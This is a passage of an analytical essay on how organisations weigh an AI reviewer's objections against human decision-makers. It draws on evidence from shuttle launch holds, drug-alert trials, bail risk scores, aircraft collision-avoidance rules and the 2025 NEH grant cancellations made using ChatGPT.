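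A workable hold puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, but sets a standard they can meet. Requiring them to prove the plan safe would have let one worried engineer ground the shuttle forever, because nobody could have proved absolutely that it would survive. STS-119 flew with some risk remaining, after a new inspection method had resolved the specific worry about the valves.

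In July 1985, after a flight had returned with damage to a backup seal in a booster, NASA placed a hold, called a launch constraint, on the flights that followed. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. According to the Commission, neither the senior official who chaired the readiness review nor the manager of the shuttle programme knew of the constraint or the waivers. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact." The booster constraint was close to being such a stop, since the manager who imposed it had waived it every time.

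Thiokol's concerns also failed to reach the next level of management. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager to whom Mulloy reported, confirmed that he had decided not to pass them on. Managers at that level had polled everyone around midday on the 27th and heard nothing about the boosters. Thiokol's engineers didn't meet to discuss the cold until that afternoon. One "no-go" would have been enough to hold the launch, but Thiokol's never reached those managers. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched had they known all the facts.

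An AI reviewer's objection could get lost in the same way. If the report goes only to the project manager whose schedule it threatens, he can waive the objection and the officer may never see it. The hospital could prevent this by sending serious objections directly to the officer and letting someone outside the project clear them.

### Software that waits for a person

In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin set out a design for armed robots that includes a component he called the ethical governor. It checks a proposed use of force against rules drawn from the laws of war and the robot's orders, and blocks the action if it would break a rule. A person can override the block, but only by explicitly accepting responsibility for what follows.

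This makes it clear who is deciding to fire while that person can still change her mind. It may also make her stop and think, though a soldier under attack could accept responsibility without thinking. Accepting responsibility doesn't tell her whether the software is right. To judge that, she needs to see which rule the action would break and what evidence the check relied on.

The governor protects people only when it recognises a problem. A stricter design would withhold every serious action until a person approved it. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) distinguishes systems whose outputs people can override from systems that require human judgement before certain actions go ahead. If the responsible person is asleep or not paying attention, a system she can override will still act, but one that needs her approval will wait.

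Seck proposes a system that sorts decisions, such as appeals against a health insurer's refusal to authorise a treatment, into four tiers. Decisions in "auto" and "spot check" take effect at once, though people later examine a 10% sample of those in "spot check". Decisions in "gate" and "hold" wait for a person. The software can move a case only to a stricter tier. GitHub allows roughly the reverse, since Copilot's approval can count but its objection can't block a change. Seck's approach is safer where mistakes do serious harm, because a software error can add a delay but can't remove a safeguard.

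The evidence for the system is thin. Seck tested it on eleven appeals and reports ten correct decisions, although the case-by-case results show two errors. Both went to a person before taking effect, as intended. But the system stopped seven of the eleven cases, and stopping seven at random would have caught both errors 38% of the time. The two systems in the comparison were prompts without such tiers, so nothing could have flagged their errors. Seck says the test is too small to support general claims about accuracy.

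### A drug alert that doctors could barely override

Hospitals have tested holds in randomised trials, though with simple rule-based alerts instead of AI. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a trial they published with colleagues in 2010 on warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial.

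In August 2006, the researchers randomly divided nearly 2,000 junior doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals into two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered the two drugs together, as was already the practice. In the other group, the ordering system refused the second drug and displayed a notice that the combination was "completely prohibited" except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the block by calling the pharmacy. They could also state that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia, but did so for only seven alerts.

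The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the group with the block, 111 of 194 alerts (57%) succeeded. In the control group, where the system only recorded when an alert would have appeared, 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) met the same standard. The ten-minute limit may overstate the block's effect, because a pharmacist who phoned half an hour later and changed the doctor's mind would not have counted. The gap is still very large. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded, so the block accounts for roughly 85 of the 111 successes.

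The trial was due to last seven months, but the ethics board ended it early because four patients in the group with the block had not received drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Strom and Schinnar checked the records and found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it was so sure the block would work that it didn't want to deprive the control group of it.

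In the group with the block, alerts concerned only 52 patients, so about one in thirteen went without a needed drug. Whether that was too many depends on how many bleeds the block prevented, which the trial didn't measure. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The board's decision was understandable, since the delays were certain and it was only likely that the block had prevented bleeds.

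The trial supports the second view's main claim, that people respond when an objection changes what they have to do next. It also exposes the view's weakest assumption, that waiting is safe. A shuttle on the pad can usually wait a day, but a patient with an infection may not be able to. The block had an exception for urgent need, but patients still waited. Clinicians may have taken "completely prohibited" literally, or meant to call the pharmacy and then got busy with someone else. A hold on urgent work therefore needs a time limit, after which the decision passes automatically to someone who can make it.

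### Why a click is not enough

A weaker rule, requiring only a response to the objection, would avoid these delays if it worked. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested such a rule with 1,963 clinicians in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, beginning in the same month. The alerts warned against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group saw a standard alert they could ignore, and the other saw an alert that required a response. Clinicians dropped the drug after 28% of the standard alerts and 25% of the alerts that required a response, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

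Forcing people to acknowledge a warning apparently achieved nothing. The two trials used different drugs and different control groups, so their results don't give a precise comparison between a click and a hold. But they fit the wider evidence reviewed by Powers and colleagues, in which hard stops did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them. Eleven studies in the review also reported side effects, such as delays and clinicians working around the block.

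Most alerts are soft, and clinicians override a large share of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a range of 49% to 96%. That range is old and wide, so it is a poor guide to how people treat alerts today, let alone objections from an AI reviewer. Researchers often blame alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant warnings start dismissing them all. But a high override rate can also mean the alerts are bad. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year at the two Philadelphia hospitals still received warfarin with the antibiotic after the trial, in some cases for good reason.

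Making every alert a hard stop would not end alert fatigue. Even in the trial of the block, the share of successful alerts peaked in the first three months and then declined steadily, although it stayed above the control group's. The hospital would do better to save holds for the few objections that are both serious and usually right. It could also make escalation easier. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* describes a trial in which doctors can click a button inside an alert to have a pharmacist review the case. A button like this might have spared some patients a delay in Philadelphia, where the researchers had deliberately made the override inconvenient. But that inconvenience may have been part of why the block worked.

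### One click to agree, a written reason to disagree

Many organisations will want the officer to write a reason when she overrides an objection, because the board may need it later. They are less likely to ask for one when she agrees with the objection. *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, a University of Kent blog post, warns that a system encourages a particular outcome if approval takes one click and rejection requires a written justification.

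The threshold from the advisory view shows how. It was *D* / (*D* + *L*), the cost of a needless stop divided by that cost plus the loss from a flawed launch. Now let *c* be what it costs the officer to write the reason, and *p* again the chance of a flaw. Going ahead despite the objection costs *p·L* + *c*, so she will hold the plan when

*p* > (*D* − *c*) / (*D* + *L*).

For the room-booking software, where *L* = *D*, the threshold was 50%, and the officer was right to go ahead despite an objection with a 31% chance of being correct. If writing the reason feels 40% as bad to her as a needless delay, the threshold drops to 30% and she stops the plan. She may well weigh the short form that heavily, even though it does the hospital less harm than that, because she has to fill it in herself at the end of a long day, while the delay mostly affects other people.

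For the patient records, where *L* = 10*D*, the same form lowers the threshold from about 9% to 5%. The decision stays the same, because an objection with a 31% chance of being right should stop the plan at either threshold. Unequal effort thus does little damage when mistakes are grave, and may even help by discouraging careless overrides. Arkin's design deliberately requires someone to accept responsibility for firing, but requires nothing to let the refusal stand. Unequal effort does more damage on routine plans, where overriding is often right but the form discourages it.

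Some alerts reduce the effort of agreeing even further. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes alerts at Sanford Health, an American health system, for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. By default, the alert removes the painkiller from the order and offers naproxen instead. This is convenient when the alert is right, but a doctor who barely read it would accept the change too.

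The written reasons also affect who gets blamed. If the officer has to explain only her overrides, the record will contain her reasons for every plan she allowed against advice, but nothing about the sound plans she stopped. After a failure, the board will find a mistaken reason that she signed. If she needlessly postpones the room-booking software, nobody will ask why. She would soon learn that agreeing is safer for her, and the objections would become final decisions in practice, even though she could override any of them.

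The simplest remedy is to require a reason of the same length for either decision. If she calls off the weekend because of the missing doses, she should have to write down what the pharmacist found in the log, just as she would if she went ahead.

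## Third view: the machine's judgement should bind where its record is better

The first two views leave the final decision with the hospital's chief operating officer. On the third view, she should keep it only if her decisions turn out better than the AI reviewer's. Suppose years of records showed that officers who overrode the tool had launched more flawed plans, and stopped more sound ones, than they would have by following its recommendations. The average override would then cost the hospital money or harm its patients, and a written reason would not prevent that.

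People who hold this view would place accountability earlier, with the person who chose the AI reviewer, decided which plans it covers and set how cautious it should be. The board can ask her how the tool performed in tests and whether she kept measuring its errors afterwards, and she can answer with figures. An officer defending a single plan can usually say only why it seemed reasonable at the time, and one case reveals little about whether the officer's judgement is good.

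Accountability for each case may also be weaker than it looks. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied American bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with judges using the recommendation to protect their reputations in case a released defendant commits a violent crime. If that is right, each judge signs the decision but can put part of the blame on the algorithm, and nobody questions the people who bought it.

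### Bail judges and risk scores

The best evidence for the third view comes from the same kind of court. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, so researchers can compare the judge's predictions with a machine's.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made this comparison for New York City. They trained a machine-learning model on past cases and tested it on others. In their simulation, jailing defendants in order of predicted risk reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, the only risk that bail judges were supposed to consider under New York law. A working-paper version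 of the study (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) reports that judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and that 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

The New York judges never saw the model's predictions, so the study can't show what happens when a person overrides a machine. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who did see risk scores. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Each judge received a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

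A judge can override a risk score for two reasons. She may agree with its ranking of defendants but be willing to take more risk, or she may think the ranking is wrong. Angelova and colleagues isolate the second reason by holding each judge's release rate fixed. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compare her results with those of releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who was merely more lenient than the algorithm's designers would match the algorithm in this comparison.

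Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the score and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. The second figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the first. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

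The other 10% of judges did better than the score. These skilled judges overrode it about as often as the others, and experience made no measurable difference. The skilled judges seem to have made better use of information that the score left out. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less skilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

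Binding every judge to the score would therefore improve the average decision but waste the skill of the best judges. One compromise is to let only the skilled judges override the score. Their skill appears to be real, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. But Angelova and colleagues warn that most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on, even though the average judge had about 610 cases. An officer who makes ten go/no-go decisions a year would need 61 years to make that many.

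### What the jailed defendants would have done

Both studies faced the problem of unobserved outcomes. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether he would have. An algorithm would release some of the people judges jailed, so its results depend on how those people would have behaved. Researchers can't assume that those people would have behaved like the defendants who were released, because judges may have noticed something in court that isn't in the records.

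Angelova and colleagues show how much this matters by assuming first that every jailed defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have misbehaved. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anything from 0% to 98%.

To narrow the range, both studies use the fact that the judge on duty gets the case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. A strict judge who predicts risk well should first jail the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the most lenient fifth of judges with the next fifth. The stricter judges could have made all their additional detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only 33.2% of those detentions came from that group. The researchers didn't have to guess what the jailed defendants would have done if released, because they could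 see what similar defendants did after the most lenient judges released them.

The simulation that produced the 24.7% figure does rely on guessed outcomes, because it also releases people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated each of these outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. The results were broadly similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have seen. The researchers also wrote that they expected courts to use algorithms as aids and were not proposing that algorithms make the decisions.

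Angelova and colleagues instead estimate what would happen if a judge released everybody. In effect, they plot a point for each of the 62 judges, showing the share of defendants she released and the share of those who then misbehaved. A line through the points, extended to a release rate of 100%, gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants, including those in jail. Repeating this for the defendants at or below each risk score gives the misconduct rate that the algorithm would have produced at each level of strictness. The method is fairly convincing because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line doesn't have to extend far beyond the data. Drawing the line differently lowers the 14.7% to 13.5% but leaves the findings about the judges much the same.

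The 14.7% is lower than the 15.9% among the defendants whom judges released, so the judges had selected slightly worse than chance. Releasing everyone would still lead to somewhat more misconduct in total, because the judges released only 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those is about 13% of all defendants.

### Pairs that do worse than the machine

Experiments outside the courts support the same conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the hospital's officer does. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference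 between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, the pair did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54), but when the person was better, the pair did better than either (*g* = 0.46). In one set of experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI was 73% accurate, and people who saw the AI's answers were 69% accurate. For photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

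Most of those experiments used older systems that sorted cases into categories, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, so they are weak evidence about current AI reviewers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an update that covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. It pools 1,955 results from 420 papers and finds much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results bear on the second comparison, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The exact figures could be off, but nearly all the studies are new and the direction of the results hasn't changed.

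These averages support a binding rule only where an organisation knows beforehand that the machine is better. In an experiment, researchers can score the person and the AI separately and see afterwards which did better. The hospital has no such scores for its plans, and the person may be better at one part of a decision and the AI at another. Respondents in the AAAI pilot rated the AI reviews higher at finding technical errors, but many complained about the AI's judgements of significance. The 2026 update found that pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this is only a correlation. That finding suggests a narrower rule, under which the hospital would accept the tool's count of missing doses as binding but leave the officer to decide how much they matter.

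People may also do badly in these experiments because they rarely get a chance to learn. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. When participants got the AI's explanations without the right answers, human–AI pairs did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, the pairs tended to do better (*g* = 0.3), but that estimate rests on 24 results and the true effect could easily be zero. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so its effect remains a hypothesis. If feedback does help, the bail judges were especially badly placed to improve, because they could never find out that they had jailed someone needlessly.

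### An instruction that pilots must follow

Aviation already has a machine instruction that overrules a human expert. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft without help from the ground. It first issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew that another aircraft may be a threat. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The system doesn't fly the aircraft, so the instruction works only if the pilots follow it.

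On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev and a Boeing 757 cargo flight collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept descending after their collision avoidance system issued a command to climb, while the Boeing's crew followed their own system's command to descend. Either aircraft could have descended safely if the other had climbed.

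The BFU blamed the air navigation company as well as the Tupolev's crew, because the company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. It also found that international rules about the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

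*SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, now requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The milder traffic advisory is not binding. *ACAS Bulletin 19* reminds pilots that they must not manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone and must keep following the controller.

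The most obvious justification is lack of time. The Boeing's crew had 36 seconds between the resolution advisory and the collision, too little to discuss who was right. The machine also has better information than the controller, whose radar is slower to update and less accurate, according to safety advice reported by FlightGlobal. Even a pilot who thinks she can see the other aircraft should obey, because she may be looking at the wrong one, and her private information is likely to mislead her.

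Everyone involved also agrees on what matters, since no passenger would accept a higher risk of collision to avoid a brief climb. Obeying the machine has a further advantage here because each crew's safe course depends on what the other does. A pilot who made slightly better predictions than the machine could still cause a collision by surprising the other crew. An officer who postpones a hospital's software doesn't have to coordinate with another crew in this way.

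The system also has a long record that people can check. The same few kinds of encounter recur worldwide, and flight recorders preserve what happened. Investigators can work out from the recorded paths how close two aircraft would have come if both crews had obeyed the system. Learmount, a FlightGlobal journalist, describes a near miss that provides this kind of evidence. A controller told the crew of a Boeing 767 to climb just before their system advised them to descend, while the crew of an Airbus A319 were following an advisory to climb. The aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally.

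The pilot also remains accountable when the instruction is binding. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* leaves her responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres that the system advises. This is stricter than the third view requires, because the regulator answers for the rule and the pilot still answers for her conduct.

### Plans that never go ahead

The hospital's officer, by contrast, has from Wednesday evening until Thursday noon, which is long enough for a pharmacist to open the log. If an objection can be checked easily, a binding rule has to do better than checking, which is harder than doing better than an unaided guess.

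She also can't build up a record like the aviation system's, because she never learns whether a plan she stopped would have failed. Take the earlier example of 1,000 plans and 260 objections, 80 of them correct. Suppose decision owners override 130 of the objections, choosing the plans that they have good reason to think safe, and 10 of those plans fail. The organisation will see that 10 of the 130 overridden objections were correct, or 8%. The tool's real accuracy is 31%, because 70 of the 130 objections that the owners accepted were also correct. The tool looks less accurate than it is because the owners chose well which objections to override, and it could have looked more accurate than it is if they had chosen badly.

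Making the objections binding would create a different blind spot by hiding much of the evidence that would show whether the rule is still justified. The organisation would launch the other 740 plans, see 20 of them fail and perhaps take the 2.7% failure rate as proof that the tool works. But a tool that objected at random would produce the same figure if only 2.7% of all plans were flawed. The bail studies could estimate the missing outcomes because judges had discretion and used it differently. If the score had bound every judge, nobody would have seen how the defendants it marked for jail behaved when free.

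An organisation could keep some of that evidence by letting a few randomly chosen plans go ahead despite an objection. This would be reasonable for a switch of room-booking software that staff can undo in a morning. For patient records, it would mean accepting a 31% chance of a flawed switch in order to collect data, and no hospital board should agree to that. The evidence is therefore hardest to collect for decisions with grave consequences, where people most want to know whether the human or the machine is right.

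Some organisations could copy the bail method. A large funder with thousands of similar applications and dozens of programme officers could assign the applications at random, but it would still have to define a good grant. Bail law gives judges a single aim. Even so, about a third of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm when they used their discretion, so more of them did well on that measure than on accuracy. Angelova and colleagues note that judges may pursue several aims at once at sentencing, while the algorithms often predict only some of them. A funder's choices resemble sentencing more than bail, as does an army's choice between finishing an operation quickly and protecting civilians.

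The tool also has to stay the same long enough for people to build a record of its performance. The city used one version of its risk score for more than three years. If the vendor of an AI reviewer replaces the underlying language model every few months, the hospital's record describes a product it no longer uses. The hospital would need a new record for each version, based on plans whose outcomes people can see, before letting that version's judgement bind.

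## Fourth view: the human's final say can be a formality

The fourth view is that an organisation can claim a person decides when her judgement makes no difference to the outcome. A rule that binds the hospital's officer to the AI reviewer at least openly gives the decision to the tool. The advisory view and the hold both depend on someone weighing the reviewer's objection. If the officer has to sign whatever the report recommends, neither rule protects the hospital's patients, and the board will still ask her to explain the result.

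A person's final say is a formality if the outcome would have been the same had she judged differently. That is usually hard to know, but occasionally she objects, and everyone can see whether the outcome changes.

### Blame falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a heavily automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to absorb some of the force and protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

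One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a co-pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Much of the blame went to the pilots. Without claiming that they flew well, Elish argues that automation had taken away much of their practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency, and that the people who designed that arrangement received far less attention.

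The hospital's officer has more control than those pilots because she has until Thursday noon and can say no-go. Whether she is a crumple zone depends on what she could have done in that time. If a pharmacist was on duty and she never asked him to open the log, the board is right to blame her. But if the hospital gave her a late report and nobody to check it, the board should start with the people who arranged that.

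### Rules that require a person

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, applies a similar argument to policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight. They include bans on decisions made by software alone and requirements that officials be free to depart from its output. Green's first criticism is that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. They follow bad outputs and override good ones, as many of the bail judges did.

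His second criticism is that such a policy makes a flawed tool look safe to adopt. The agency can point to the official with the final say, and the vendor can say that its product only advises. When the tool does harm, the official takes the blame instead of the people who chose it. This is harder to prove than the first criticism, because it implies that some agencies would have rejected a tool if nobody had promised them oversight. But it is plausible. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score at sentencing partly because they kept their discretion.

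Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify that use and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the case and could reject it.

The hospital could easily collect some of this evidence. It could take twenty old plans whose outcomes it knows, insert a false objection into ten of the AI reviewer's reports, and give its managers the usual evening to respond. If they accepted eight of the ten false objections, the hospital would learn before any patient was at risk that their final say offered little protection.

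One objection is that removing the person leaves nobody to question. A board can make an officer explain her signature, and knowing this may make her read more carefully. This is a good argument against automating a decision and doing nothing else, but a weaker one against Green, who, like people who hold the third view, wants those who chose the tool to answer for it. However, his remedy works only on institutions that follow procedures, and in one of the best-documented cases of AI in a government decision, the officials didn't follow them.

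### A one-line question about 1,400 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that Congress created in 1965 to support work in the humanities, including scholarship, museums and archives. In early April 2025, grant recipients received notices ending more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and individual writers sued. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* of 7 May 2026, which draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the officials involved. The officials were making go/no-go decisions about plans already under way, so an objection to a grant was a reason to cancel it.

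NEH normally decides slowly. Panels of scholars review each application, the staff make recommendations, a council that includes 26 private citizens advises, and the chair decides. Adam Wolfson, who has twice served as acting chair, testified that chairs accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the peer review. The chairs' final say was still real because they could have rejected the recommendations. Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of cancelled grants in his roughly twenty years at the agency, and the examples he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms.

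After taking office in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. For each grant made since January 2021, NEH's staff rated the connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, the agency's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities projects. Wolfson sent them the staff's spreadsheet of ratings the next day.

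Fox then reviewed the grants rated N/A, in which people who knew the agency's work had found nothing that the president's orders covered. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted he wasn't sure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

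The words "at all" made it very easy to get a yes from ChatGPT, because most work in the humanities has some connection with culture, identity or the public. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a whaling museum that had described its planned exhibition as inclusive, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome, and a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. The answer was also yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for one for veterans and others in West Texas.

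These answers were poor findings, because nobody could check them without first deciding what DEI meant. At 120 characters, or about twenty words, they were also too short to explain how strong a connection was or why it mattered. Fox copied the explanations word for word into spreadsheets, in a column headed "DEI Rationale", and from then on a yes counted as a decision on the grant. The government couldn't name any grant that Fox had kept after reading ChatGPT's explanation and disagreeing with it.

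### The acting chairman objects

Michael McDonald was NEH's acting chairman at the time, and Congress had given the chair the power over the agency's grants. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the explanations in the lists he received. He later testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel.

On 31 March, Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to remain on its side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald. On 1 April, McDonald emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant when the stated rationale showed no DEI component. But he added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation.

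McDonald's objection was sound even though he didn't know where the explanations had come from. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that several didn't support cancelling the grants. One concerned a project to digitise old medical books with paper flaps that readers can lift. ChatGPT had linked the project to DEI on the grounds that filling a gap in digitisation would promote "inclusivity". McDonald said this mischaracterised the grant.

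DOGE's staff drafted the notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom as an electronic signature, and sent them from an address outside NEH. The version that McMahon reproduces told grantees to send urgent questions to McDonald's email address. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, and it said the grant failed to comply with its terms, though DOGE had not checked whether it did. Some of NEH's senior staff were as surprised as the grantees. The agency's chief information officer told one grantee that DOGE had cancelled the award and that people like himself "didn't realize it was happening."

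This is close to what Elish describes, since the people who made the decision directed the complaints to a man who had argued against part of it. But McDonald had more choice than the pilots in her example. He let DOGE use his name, and if he had refused, Fox would have had to send the notices under someone else's.

DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept, most of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

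McDonald later claimed under oath that he "was the final decider". McMahon rejected this because of McDonald's email and because he couldn't explain DOGE's choices. For example, he didn't know why it had kept a grant to add entries on the Revolutionary era to an encyclopedia of Virginia. Her reasoning suggests a test for any decision owner, since someone who really weighed a set of choices can usually explain what decided at least some of them.

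### A record without the tool in it

When the plaintiffs sued, the government gave the court 27 documents as the official record of the decision. None explained who had chosen the grants or by what criteria, and none mentioned ChatGPT, so McMahon knew nothing about the tool when she temporarily blocked the cancellations in July 2025. In December she ordered the government to complete the record, and it eventually produced about 3,700 more documents.

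It did so reluctantly. According to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the plaintiffs complained that the government had refused to search DOGE's records at all. In February 2026, McMahon wrote that she was "quite tired" of these disputes and demanded the documents by Monday, even if it was a holiday.

Other evidence may be permanently lost. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had all used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and McDonald had set his messages to disappear within days. McMahon declined to penalise the government for the lost messages. The plaintiffs had won without them and hadn't proved that the officials meant to keep evidence from the court.

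The original record would have satisfied anyone checking only that a person with the right title had signed. Only a lawsuit, several court orders and hours of sworn testimony revealed that the signature meant very little. Most people who receive an unfavourable decision can't afford such an inquiry, so similar cases could easily go unnoticed.

### "Chosen instrument"

McMahon found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment by punishing viewpoints and perceived political associations. They violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by singling out grants by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. And DOGE had no authority from Congress to cancel NEH's grants.

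The government argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", because DOGE had selected the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She held that when a government adopts an AI's classifications as part of an official act, the classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

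The ruling rejects the excuse that the software did it, which people who hold the fourth view fear most. But it concerns what the Constitution requires of the federal government, so it doesn't settle whether a private hospital is accountable for its AI reviewer. It also doesn't forbid agencies from screening grants with AI. DOGE would have lacked authority even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application in full.

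McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds. She did not order it to pay the money, which the grantees may have to seek in a different court.

WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported on the day of the ruling that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. In August 2025, the scholarly associations had appealed McMahon's dismissal of some of their claims. Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing. A higher court could reject McMahon's legal conclusions, for instance by deciding that disputes over grant money belong in a different court. It would be less likely to change her account of who did what, because that account rests largely on the officials' own emails and testimony.

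### Did the officials believe ChatGPT?

One reading of the case is that Fox and Cavanaugh deferred to the model, a severe form of automation bias. They didn't know the field, the tool gave confident answers, and they copied those answers without checking them. Some of the results are hard to explain any other way. Someone looking for DEI by hand is unlikely to have picked a museum of ornamental metalwork or old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra.

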